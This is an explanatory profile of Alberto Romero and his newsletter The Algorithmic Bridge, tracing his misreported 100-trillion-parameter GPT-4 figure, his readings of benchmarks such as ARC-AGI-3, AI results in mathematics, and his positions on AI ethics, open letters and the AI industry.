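# Alberto Romero's essays on AI progress, hype and culture

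## Alberto Romero, his newsletter and the false GPT-4 figure

Alberto Romero is a Spanish writer who has published The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about artificial intelligence, since June 2022. He writes for people outside the field about new AI models, the companies that build them, and the technology's effects on culture and work. He has based his claims on very different kinds of evidence, including demonstrations, test scores, the conduct of AI companies, his own observation, and what other people had told a reporter. His most widely spread mistake, which came from a second-hand report, was telling readers in 2021 that OpenAI's next language model would have 100 trillion parameters. The number kept circulating long after he corrected it.

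Romero has a degree in aerospace engineering, which he joked in The Algorithmic Bridge (2024) has only made him uncomfortably aware of the noises during take-off. He then spent about three years as a machine-learning engineer, according to the notes to a podcast interview, LA PIPA Studios' *Alberto Romero · Cambrian-AI Research* (2022). He also worked as an analyst at the research firm CambrianAI, where he specialised in large language models, according to *Alberto Romero*, his author note on the data-science site KDnuggets. On his newsletter's subscription page, he calls himself "a writer who once tried to be an engineer".

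In the launch post of The Algorithmic Bridge, he wrote that his friends and family knew almost nothing about a technology that already picked their search results, songs and videos. He wanted to build a bridge between algorithms and people. He told his first subscribers that AI systems "are dumb", finding patterns in data without understanding the world, and that the people who build them bear the responsibility for the consequences. He allowed that this could change, and his later judgments of models are much more generous.

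About 700 readers followed him from Medium, the blogging platform where he had started. ChatGPT came out five months after the launch, and the audience grew with it. The Algorithmic Bridge's anniversary post gives 13,000 subscribers after one year and more than 26,000 after two, of whom 1,140 paid. In May 2025, in *Three-Year Birthday Offer*, he reported 37,000 subscribers and said he was now financially independent. YesPress' *Alberto Romero*, a profile from 2026, puts the number above 40,000. That figure is rough, since the same profile says he joined CambrianAI in 2024, while the podcast notes place him there two years earlier.

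The newsletter's income comes from subscriptions, which cost $5 a month at first and $12 for new subscribers from July 2025. Romero takes no advertising, sponsors or partnerships, and argues that this lets him say things as he sees them. It frees him from depending on the companies he writes about, but he still depends on his readers. He gained 830 paying subscribers in 2023 and only 160 in 2024, and in his review of 2024 he admitted that during the slump he leaned towards whatever he thought would interest his audience. He also described a constant trade-off between being first with a story and being good, which he had faced before he started the newsletter.

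### GPT-3 and the appeal of size

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It can write whole articles or answer questions by adding each predicted word to the text and predicting again. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to turn the input into a prediction. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time, over enormous amounts of text, to improve the predictions.

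OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and Romero's early articles on Medium were largely about it. In *A Complete Overview of GPT-3* (2021), he explained what was new. A user could type two English sentences with their Spanish translations, then a third English sentence alone, and the model would translate it, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate. Human judges distinguished its news articles from human ones 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The article also covers the "wild hype" around the model, its biases, its potential for fake news, its environmental cost and the critics who denied that it understood anything.

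GPT-3 worked much like its predecessor GPT-2 but was about a hundred times larger. Romero concluded that it had strengthened the "bigger is better" side in the long argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as "an AI capable of doing anything a human can do". OpenAI's definition, which the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* quotes, is narrower: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". If increasing size led to AGI, people could use a parameter count for GPT-4 to estimate roughly how close to AGI OpenAI expected to get.

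### The 100-trillion-parameter story

The figure came from Andrew Feldman, founder and chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. In August 2021, Will Knight of Wired wrote *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, about a system that Cerebras claimed could run a network with 120 trillion connections. The largest models then had about one trillion. Cerebras had tried the system only with synthetic parameters, because no model of that size existed. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," Feldman told Knight, adding that it would not be ready for "several years".

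Romero knew as soon as he read this that it was "a banger". On 11 September he published *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2021) in Towards Data Science, a Medium publication. The headline continued with "500x the Size of GPT-3" and left out Feldman's "about". In the text Romero quoted Feldman, but also wrote in his own words that the model would come out in "a few years". The article drew 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches, and by his account it was at first the only source for the number besides Wired.

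He identified both changes himself in *GPT-4*, the apology he wrote for The Algorithmic Bridge between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He should have inferred from "about" that GPT-4 did not yet have a fixed size, and from "several years" that Feldman might have had a later model in mind. He does not mention a third warning sign that seems at least as important. Feldman was selling machines for models of this size, so a forecast that OpenAI would soon build one was good for business. This does not mean that Feldman invented the figure, but it was a good reason to ask OpenAI about it. Knight quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and an investor in Cerebras, but not on the size of GPT-4. Altman said that it would be great if Cerebras' hardware were more capable than current machines, and that he was "optimistic" that a model 100 times larger would be smarter.

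Altman denied the figure soon afterwards in an online question-and-answer session, whose participants he asked to keep the contents private. Some shared them anyway, but Romero waited until April 2022, when he published *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It* and remarked that "seven months is a reasonable time margin". That places the denial in about September 2021, the same month as his original article. Altman's request explains why Romero did not quote him earlier. It is a weaker excuse for leaving the original claim uncorrected, since Romero could have noted that the figure was doubtful without revealing what Altman had said. The correction also understated his error by saying he had "hypothesized" the 100 trillion figure, which he had published as a plain statement.

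In the same article, Romero made a new forecast that GPT-4 would have between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and his reasoning was decent for the time. Since 2020, companies had followed research by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who advised using extra computing power mostly to add parameters. DeepMind had just found that the amount of training data matters as much. Its model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly four times the usual data, beat models several times its size. Altman had also said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 and would handle only text. Romero also guessed that it would be a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every input, and reported estimates of a release around July or August 2022.

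Most of this turned out to be wrong. GPT-4 launched on 14 March 2023, and the next day Romero (2023) began his list in *GPT-4 in 10 Keys* with the point that it was a good multimodal model, meaning one that works with more than text. Later leaks described a model that was neither dense nor close to GPT-3 in size. Although Altman led OpenAI, his remarks from a year and a half before the launch were a poor guide to what the company released.

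By November 2022 Romero was labeling hearsay as such. In *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley*, Romero (2022) reported that several unnamed sources had said the model would arrive between December and February, and he again debunked the 100 trillion figure. The official launch came two weeks after that window, but the sources were right if one counts Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was already running GPT-4 in February.

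After ChatGPT came out, millions of people took an interest in what would follow it. Two images on Twitter comparing GPT-3 with a GPT-4 of the false size drew 5 million views between them, and similar posts spread on LinkedIn and Reddit. By then Romero's April correction had about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original article, which carried a notice marked "IMPORTANT" saying it was outdated. Romero had expected people to trace the number back to its source and find the notice, but few did. The writer of the newsletter Why Try AI replied to his apology and admitted to having spread the figure, possibly after reading Romero's article and then seeing the figure in infographics. The writer then amended three old posts.

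### What the real number was

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the false figure can only be compared with press reports. The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters* covers two of them. The news site Semafor, citing eight anonymous sources, gave one trillion. A later leak described eight models of 220 billion parameters each, joined as a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network process any given input. The total is 1.76 trillion, which some reports round to 1.8 trillion.

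| Who gave the figure | When | Parameters | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 1 |
| Feldman, for GPT-4 | August 2021 | 100 trillion | about 570 |
| Romero's correction | April 2022 | 175–280 billion | 1 to 1.6 |
| Semafor's sources | March 2023 | 1 trillion | about 6 |
| The mixture-of-experts leak | June 2023 | 1.76 trillion | about 10 |

According to these reports, the famous figure was 57 to 100 times too high, and Romero's replacement figure was too low by a factor of 3.6 to 10.

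OpenAI's 98-page technical report on GPT-4 contained "no further details about the architecture (including model size)". Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reported growing criticism from researchers. Romero joined in with *How OpenAI Fooled Us All*, which he opened with an invented press release in which OpenAI announces that its GPT-7 is an AGI, declines to explain how it works, and gives nobody the means to check. He conceded that a private company may put survival ahead of sharing. But he was angry that OpenAI had won its early supporters as a non-profit committed to openness, and still talked as if it held the moral high ground while its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave competition as the main reason for the secrecy. Romero's later work shows a broader distrust of AI companies.

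Without an official number, outsiders had only rumours, and Romero continued to report them, though with more care than in 2021. When a Microsoft executive in Germany revealed that GPT-4 was a week away, Romero (2023), in *What You May Have Missed #21*, reported the news along with the doubts about its source. The news proved correct within days. In *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, he named the people behind the mixture-of-experts leak, George Hotz of the self-driving startup Comma.ai and Soumith Chintala of Meta. He pointed out that neither worked at OpenAI and advised readers to take the claim with a grain of salt. But he gave these cautions only in the text, and the headline presented the leak as fact.

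### The apology and a reader's complaint

Romero wrote at the top of his apology, "I'm responsible", and later added "at least in part", since other people had also repeated Feldman's claim. In 2021 the story had seemed like a scoop to him, and he had not yet worked out how to present information that might be false. He now tries to frame each claim according to how far he trusts its source. He worried about his reputation, but also that people who expected a 100-trillion-parameter marvel would be disappointed by the real GPT-4. Enough disappointment could help bring on an "AI winter", a period when interest and funding for the field fall sharply, though he did not expect one.

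He also answered a comment on his November rumours article. The reader praised him for eventually debunking the hype, but complained that "you spend a lot of time building up the hype before deflating it". Romero did not fully agree, arguing that a debunker has to reach people who are not already convinced. He mostly agreed with AI ethics critics, who put present harms such as bias first, but thought they lost their audience by refusing to take other people's excitement or fear seriously. He also saw nothing wrong with writing about popular subjects if he handled them with integrity, because nobody would read him on dull ones.

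Both replies defend his choice of subject and tone, but the reader had complained about order and proportion within an article, and had a point. The GPT-3 overview runs in the order the reader objected to, from the "craziest experiments" through the hype to the problems. He corrected the 100 trillion figure in a different article seven months later, so anyone who had read only the first would have missed the correction.

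### The GPT-5 rumour

Romero had thought GPT-5 would most likely be released right after the American election of November 2024, as he reminded his subscribers that month in *15 Things I Think About GPT-5* (Romero, 2024). That was nine months too early. In *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, published in January 2025, he argued that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use. There was no rumour behind the title, and he wrote in the second paragraph that this was "pure speculation", that he had no leaks, and that he was building the theory as he went.

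He based it on events at Anthropic, a rival company. Anthropic had promised a large model, Claude Opus 3.5, but in October 2024 it released an improved version of its mid-sized Sonnet instead. Bloomberg reported that Opus 3.5 was better than its predecessor, but not by enough to justify what it cost to run. The research firm SemiAnalysis then reported that Anthropic had used Opus 3.5 to produce training material for Sonnet. Engineers call this distillation, and it lets a company use a large, expensive model to train a smaller one that is cheap enough to sell. Romero argued that OpenAI, with 300 million weekly users to serve, was under the same pressure. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, had estimated that OpenAI's model at the time, GPT-4o, had only about 200 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4, and thought it had probably been distilled from a larger model.

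Erdil had also estimated the cost of running a model fifty times the size of GPT-4. It would have around 100 trillion parameters, which happens to be the false figure once given for GPT-4, and would cost about $3,000 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) it produced.

Romero's last argument concerned Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which licensed only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. If OpenAI's board declared that a system had reached AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to it, so both companies had a reason to hold back any model that might raise the question. He thought it plausible that OpenAI would never release GPT-5, and ended with the prospect of the leading laboratories pulling away from the public for good.

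OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A few days earlier, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5*, Romero had written of his theory that "I was right", with the large exception that the hidden teacher was another, unnamed model. He cited a report by The Information that the big model OpenAI had intended as GPT-5 had fallen short of expectations, and that the company had settled for calling it GPT-4.5. The closest thing to the GPT-5 he had described in his original essay therefore went on sale within weeks of that essay. One of his readers had objected in January that a company could always sell a large model at a higher price and risk only disappointment, which is close to what happened. GPT-4.5 was slow and expensive, and OpenAI soon withdrew it from the service it sells to developers, which supports Romero's argument about cost. The part of the theory he kept, that OpenAI has an unnamed teacher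 model, is plausible but very hard for an outsider to check.

GPT-5 did not change everything either. OpenAI presented it as "a significant step along the path to AGI", but the University of Edinburgh article found the grounds for that claim "remarkably unspectacular". In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), John Licato of the University of South Florida described GPT-5 as ordinary science, in which small changes accumulate until someone calls the result a major release.

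Similar theories still circulate. In August 2026, Dylan Patel suggested that Anthropic had finished training a model named Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Patel is the founder of SemiAnalysis, and his team had supplied the Opus 3.5 story. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) reported that AI news accounts were sharing the idea with siren emojis.

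## Claims about what AI can do, based on demonstrations and test scores

In November 2022 Romero denied that language models could reason, but in August 2026 he called their best mathematical work "strictly superhuman". He relied mostly on demonstrations and on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. He distrusted benchmarks from the beginning, but several times he praised a model for its scores before he could try it.

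### From Galactica to o3

Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, in November 2022, and its researchers wrote that it could reason about scientific knowledge. It beat the best general models on scientific benchmarks. When scientists tried it, it stated invented facts in an authoritative tone, and Meta soon shut the demo down. Romero, who had also tested it, wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that Galactica failed under real-world conditions, "in contrast to benchmarks". He concluded that it had no understanding and did no reasoning, and he complained that researchers could stretch the word "reasoning", which appeared 34 times in Meta's paper, to fit whatever the model did.

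Two weeks later he was much more impressed. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *ChatGPT Is the World's Best Chatbot*, he repeated that such models made things up, but he also saw trouble ahead for critics of the hype, who tried questions until the model produced something foolish. The blogger Gwern had pointed out that trials like these can prove the presence of knowledge in a model, but not its absence. Romero added that once a model's faults became hard enough to find, critics would have no blunders left to show, and nobody would believe them. That was a good warning about anti-hype, the habit of dismissing real abilities along with false claims. He also made a poor forecast, that "No one would ever use Google again" once language models became more reliable.

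Romero was still critical of AI hype in August 2023, when a supposed room-temperature superconductor was exciting the internet. *The LK-99 Superconductor Buzz Has Exposed the Trap* (Romero, 2023) refers to "the absurdity of AI hype".

Google announced its Gemini models that December, and within hours Romero praised them in *The Best AI Model in the World*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. He admitted that he had not tested them. He relied on Google's own results, in which the largest version beat GPT-4 on 17 of 18 benchmarks, by a few points at most, and he called the demonstration video "a clear display" of Gemini's abilities. The video looked like a live spoken conversation, but Google had made it with still frames and typed prompts, as Android Authority reported. A Google vice-president insisted that the video was "completely real" and only shortened, Robison (2023) reports in *Google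 VP Sissie Hsiao*.

Romero defended his headline in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Nothing Is a ‘ChatGPT Killer’*. He had said that Gemini's scores suggested it was the best model, not that it would kill ChatGPT, and he now added that beating GPT-4 on a benchmark "doesn't mean anything in the real world". This fairly answers readers who had confused the two claims, but it leaves "the best AI model in the world" with little meaning. That headline was stronger than its evidence, like the one about 100 trillion parameters, and what he wrote about the video was wrong.

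In July 2024, Romero chose a mathematics system as the year's most important AI news. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while ordinary chatbots still ranked 9.9 below 9.11. In *Google's Math System is the Most Important AI News This Year*, Romero (2024) stressed that AlphaProof was not a pure language model. A language model suggested solutions, and a search method borrowed from a chess program looked for the right one. He expected mathematics to be the first step towards scientific discovery by AI. That was a good prediction, although the models that amazed him in 2026 were general-purpose ones.

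The change began with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier models used about the same computing power on every question. OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding useful reasoning, and let it spend longer on harder problems. In *OpenAI o1*, Romero (2024) singled out two graphs as the most important. They showed that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the computing power used in training, and at least as much with the power used in answering. Models could now improve without growing, so he lost his old interest in parameter counts. He also collected o1's mistakes, such as counting two r's in "strawberry", and complained that a reasoning model with such faults "just takes more time to fail".

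On 7 December 2024, in *What Did You Think Getting Closer to AGI Would Be Like?*, Romero (2024) predicted that this kind of scaling would surprise people and then hit a ceiling short of AGI. Thirteen days later, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that most people find easy and on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. "My priors won't survive this reckoning," Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future*. Three days later, he was slightly more cautious. In *8 Insights to Make Sense of OpenAI o3*, Romero (2024) warned that nobody outside OpenAI could yet tell whether the demonstration was faithful, but said he would assume it was.

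The caution was sensible. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 scored 75.7% within the normal spending limit and needed 172 times as much computing power to reach the higher score. In April 2025 OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested.

### The yearly predictions

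Romero has published a list of predictions every December since 2022. In *Top 7 AI Predictions for 2023*, Romero (2022) says he first had ChatGPT write a list as an experiment and found it "plausible but generic and boring". His seven predictions for 2024, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, included very cheap language models, an open-source model that matched GPT-4, and Ilya Sutskever leaving OpenAI for a competitor. Sutskever left, but to found a company. Romero also predicted that benchmarks would stop being the gold standard, but he ended 2024 by telling readers to update everything they knew because of o3's scores.

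The most interesting prediction in Romero's *20 Predictions For AI in 2025* (2024) was that giving models more time to think would work, but only in "formalizable areas like math, coding, and science". He returned to this idea in his essay on mathematics.

In *20 Predictions for AI in 2026*, Romero (2025) rated his earlier predictions "not bad" overall. He admitted that he tends to prefer safer predictions and promised to be more specific so that readers could hold him accountable. Only paying subscribers can do this, because the new list and his marks for the old one are both paywalled.

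### One benchmark and two scores

In July 2026 Romero examined how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had done on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of his favourite benchmark. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model, scored 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Romero considers this score scandalously bad because people "reliably score >90%", and scandalously good because no general-purpose model had come close to it. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

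The comparison with people is weaker than Romero suggested. He took the model's 7.8% score to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, but the score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

Romero explained the low score better. ARC Prize had found that Sol almost always figured out how a game worked but then failed to carry out a long plan. He compared Sol to a person with enough intelligence but too little short-term memory, and concluded that reaching 50% now depended on "scaffolding", the software around a model, rather than on greater intelligence.

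Three weeks later, OpenAI published evidence for this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A model plays a game through a program called a harness, which shows it the board, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its previous moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

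OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with only a sixth as much output. OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but the model was the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted general settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses built for the test.

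ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reports two scores for the model, which OpenAI launched eight weeks after Romero's July essay.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
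| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns measure different things. With the standard harness, every company's model plays under the same minimal conditions and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The other setup is closer to what customers get, and Astra scored above 96% there even with its reasoning effort turned off. It also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

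Romero's diagnosis was about half right. Memory made a large difference, but Sol scored below 50% even with it, and Astra scored above 60% without it. He had also remarked that, if the trend continued, models would exhaust the benchmark by the end of the year, and they did so in September.

### Why he turned to reality

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organisation had said at the outset that a perfect score would not prove a model was an AGI. A reader commenting on Romero's July essay had similarly argued that the test can rule out human-level intelligence but can never confirm it. Romero had written that there could be no AGI until models had beaten every version of ARC-AGI, "and even then, we may have to wait".

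He published *GPT-6 Astra: Too Good* on 4 September, again before he could use the model. Astra had nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and unreleased models were settling old conjectures. Romero argued that asking how good a model is now makes as little sense as asking whether a chess program can beat Magnus Carlsen, since they all can. He considered it more useful to ask whether a model does a person's work cheaply or without supervision, but from the early reports he thought Astra passed those tests too. He therefore concluded that "the only benchmark left is reality".

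By this he meant effects that anyone could notice. He asked whether Astra would raise world output by 5% or 10% in a year, end poverty, or write a passable literary essay, which he thinks AI still cannot do. He had made a similar argument about Galactica in 2022, when he contrasted its good scores with its bad output. In April 2025, *Weekly Top Picks #105* (Romero, 2025) passed on the complaint that public reports of AI performance do not match its real-world value. By 2026, however, he accepted that the output was excellent and doubted that it would change the world quickly.

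His reason was that people confuse superintelligence with omnipotence. Even a superhuman AI is limited by the laws of physics and by how quickly people change their habits. He expected that humanity would take "many years" to learn to use such systems, even without a financial crash or a moratorium, and that the view from the window would be much the same in three years.

### What the machines did to mathematics

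He had worked out this argument a month earlier in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, a 10,000-word essay on recent AI results in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July GPT-5.6 proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour, and Anthropic's Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of Astra and said finding them cost roughly $2,000.

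Romero thought that AI had become very good at mathematics before other fields because mathematical answers can be checked. A developer can reward a model whenever it gets a problem right, and repeat this until the model is very good. Mathematicians have also spent centuries writing down exactly why each step follows from the last, while nobody can fully write down how to turn a screw or why a sentence by Proust is beautiful. He concluded that mathematics is "easy for AI", though not easy in itself.

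Romero deserves some credit here, because he had predicted this for 2025. In May of that year, *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself* (Romero, 2025) described AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes many programs and an automatic evaluator selects the best. People don't need to know the solution in advance, but they do need to know how to recognise one. Later events also fit the explanation. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. But Romero did not think that work without checkable answers would always be beyond AI. He wrote that AI fails at other things only because "it doesn't have the right data yet".

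Romero distinguished more firmly between solving problems and posing them. He said AI had offered "no new math, no new conjectures", and that solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the prime numbers, would not make a machine Riemann's equal, because Riemann had to think of it. Noam Brown of OpenAI said much the same about Astra. Romero was also persuaded by a DeepMind researcher's paper arguing that language models can draw conclusions from premises but cannot come up with new premises. Many of the summer's results were counterexamples, which mathematicians generally find less impressive than proofs.

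Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner who now works at OpenAI, regards this kind of distinction as moving the goalposts. He says that obstacles that looked serious one, two or three years ago have gone, and he sees no reason why theory-building should be different. Romero put this objection in a footnote, but it deserved more room, partly because his own successive claims support it. He first said that language models could not reason, then that reasoning models failed at easy questions, and now that superhuman problem-solvers cannot invent theories. Tsimerman also said that he had spent more than 80% of his research time trying to solve a problem he already knew. If that is typical, AI could take over most of a mathematician's work without posing any questions itself.

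Events in autumn 2026 made Romero's position harder to defend. He had expected a later Astra to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2027, but a proof made with AI arrived in November 2026. As with ARC-AGI-3, his predicted date was too late. Strictly speaking, the result still fits his position, because a machine was solving a problem posed by a human. The Unique Games proof is harder to reconcile with it. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. Romero had written that AI could search the abandoned corridors of mathematics but had no idea how to build a new wing. Although a new construction for an old problem is not a new theory, inventing one is certainly a form of building.

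The essay's most ambitious claim is that a discovery has value only when people understand it. Instructions for a hydrogen bomb among Julius Caesar's papers would not have helped him conquer Gaul, because no Roman could have used them. Similarly, Fable's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture meant little to others until the mathematician Terence Tao had worked through it at length. Romero inferred that people would keep a role as interpreters, though he admitted there would be fewer such jobs than there are mathematicians. He also worried that proofs, including wrong but convincing ones, would accumulate faster than anyone could understand them.

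In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. Their declaration supports Romero's view of the value of mathematics to mathematicians, but he made his claim about the value of anything at all, which is too strong. He himself reports that AlphaEvolve had saved 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google would have saved just as much if no engineer had understood why the new method worked.

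Interpreting may not remain a human job. A reader who had been interviewing mathematicians told Romero that some of them expect AI to become better at that too. In another footnote, Romero conceded that his claim would fail if AI made sense of its own discoveries and people only watched.

Romero concluded from the need for human understanding that the world "moves at the speed of meat", a line he repeated in September. The best later evidence for this comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads also lagged behind coding activity. An extra 30% is still a lot, but most of the additional code had not turned into new products, as one would expect if people were the bottleneck.

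The same figures are a problem for Romero's last benchmark, looking out of the window. Anyone who judged the AI by releases alone would have missed most of the increase in coding. If people set the pace of change, the world may change slowly whether AI is very capable or mediocre, so Romero can't judge how capable it is by how much the world has changed.

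## Claims about AI companies and AI risk, based on what companies say and do

Romero has tried to stay out of every camp in the debate about AI. AI-risk advocates think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, AI ethics critics want companies and governments to deal with present harms first, and sceptics doubt that the technology is as capable or as important as its makers say. In *The World Must Reconcile AI Skepticism and AI Optimism*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, he saw a "non-trivial probability" that AI would do more harm than good on its current course, but he also called it one of the best quests humanity has ever embarked on, if "done well". These views are compatible, but hardly any outcome could prove them wrong, so his reactions to particular events are a better guide to where he stands.

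### Ethicists, open letters and regulation

In the first months of his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero often quoted AI ethicists. He agreed with them about biased systems, the lack of accountability, and companies that took people's work as training data without consent or pay. By May 2023 he had mostly stopped quoting them, and he gave his reasons in *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*. He agreed that the danger came from corporations and their executives, but the ethicists made that case by ridiculing what the models could do, and he thought this would lose them their audience.

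His main example was the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It describes a language model as a program that strings words together by probability, without regard to their meaning. Klein's *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* describes the paper's larger question as how anyone could keep building such models when they were so clearly biased, incomplete and harmful. Romero thought the paper's points still held, but that people now used the phrase to deny any progress at all. He considered it trivially true that ChatGPT is a stochastic parrot, but thought it was also more than that. He quoted at length Kristian Lum, a University of Chicago professor, who argued that research on harms becomes more urgent if the models are powerful.

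That was good advice, and later models made the dismissals look worse. But one of his reasons was bad. He told ethicists to drop the argument about intelligence "even if you're mostly right", because they could not fight the perception of millions of people, but the popularity of a belief is no evidence that a model understands anything. He also refused to quote the people he was complaining about, so his readers could not judge whether they were as hostile as he said.

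Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that researchers cited in the letter soon attacked it. Romero agreed with the letter's intention, though not with all its premises. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work*, he predicted that nobody would stop. He argued that people rarely make sacrifices because of a forecast and learn only after a disaster. The Manhattan Project's physicists had known that the atomic bomb was dangerous and built it anyway. He summed up the policy of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as "keep going until we fuck it up", and thought it might take something like Hiroshima to convince the most stubborn.

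More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and the companies carried on. But Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop them, so Romero's prediction was a safe one. A reader had raised a harder problem in a comment on the essay, asking what would have happened if Germany had built the bomb while America held back. Romero explains why people ignore warnings, but not what a country should do if its rivals ignore them.

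A one-sentence statement released at the end of May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among the signatories. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30*, Romero collected a dozen reactions, most of them critical, and asked whether anyone could really compare AGI with atomic bombs. He argued that physicists had centuries of tested theory behind them, while AI researchers knew very little about AGI. He also suspected the signatories of some self-importance. His question about the comparison is fair, but he had made much the same comparison himself that spring, when it suited his argument about human folly.

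Romero had already written about the role of ignorance in AI fears when Hinton left Google to warn the public. In *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, Romero (2023) wrote, "He's not worried because he knows, but because he doesn't know." He respected Hinton's alarm and thought journalists had mistaken it for a forecast. He was less sympathetic to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction for much longer but was, in Romero's view, "not an AI expert". At this stage Romero wanted caution, as AI-risk advocates did, but he did not share their expectation of doom.

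Romero feared that if the ethicists lost their credibility, "interested voices" would steer lawmakers towards the wrong problems. That same month, Altman told the US Senate that government intervention would be "critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*), and he proposed an agency to license powerful models. At his first major hearing of Donald Trump's second term, he had moved to "opposing all meaningful regulation", as Zvi put it in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. By April 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all spending money on politics to influence the rules, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*. Romero was right to worry about the companies' influence, although Altman ultimately used his influence to argue for fewer rules.

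### Reading beliefs from job changes

In the summer of 2025, Meta was hiring researchers away from OpenAI, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were saying that AGI was one to five years away. *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry* (Romero, 2025) argued that the researchers' moves showed what they really believed. People who expected AGI that soon would stay where they were, because they were already rich and no raise would be worth missing its arrival. Romero compared the laboratories to ships on a voyage of conquest. A sailor would change ships only if all the ships were going to arrive together, which he thought unlikely, or if none would arrive at all. He therefore concluded that no laboratory was close to AGI. He named Ilya Sutskever, who had refused to sell his company for $32 billion, as an exception. He also allowed that the others might not be lying, and might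 instead have mistaken a wish for a belief.

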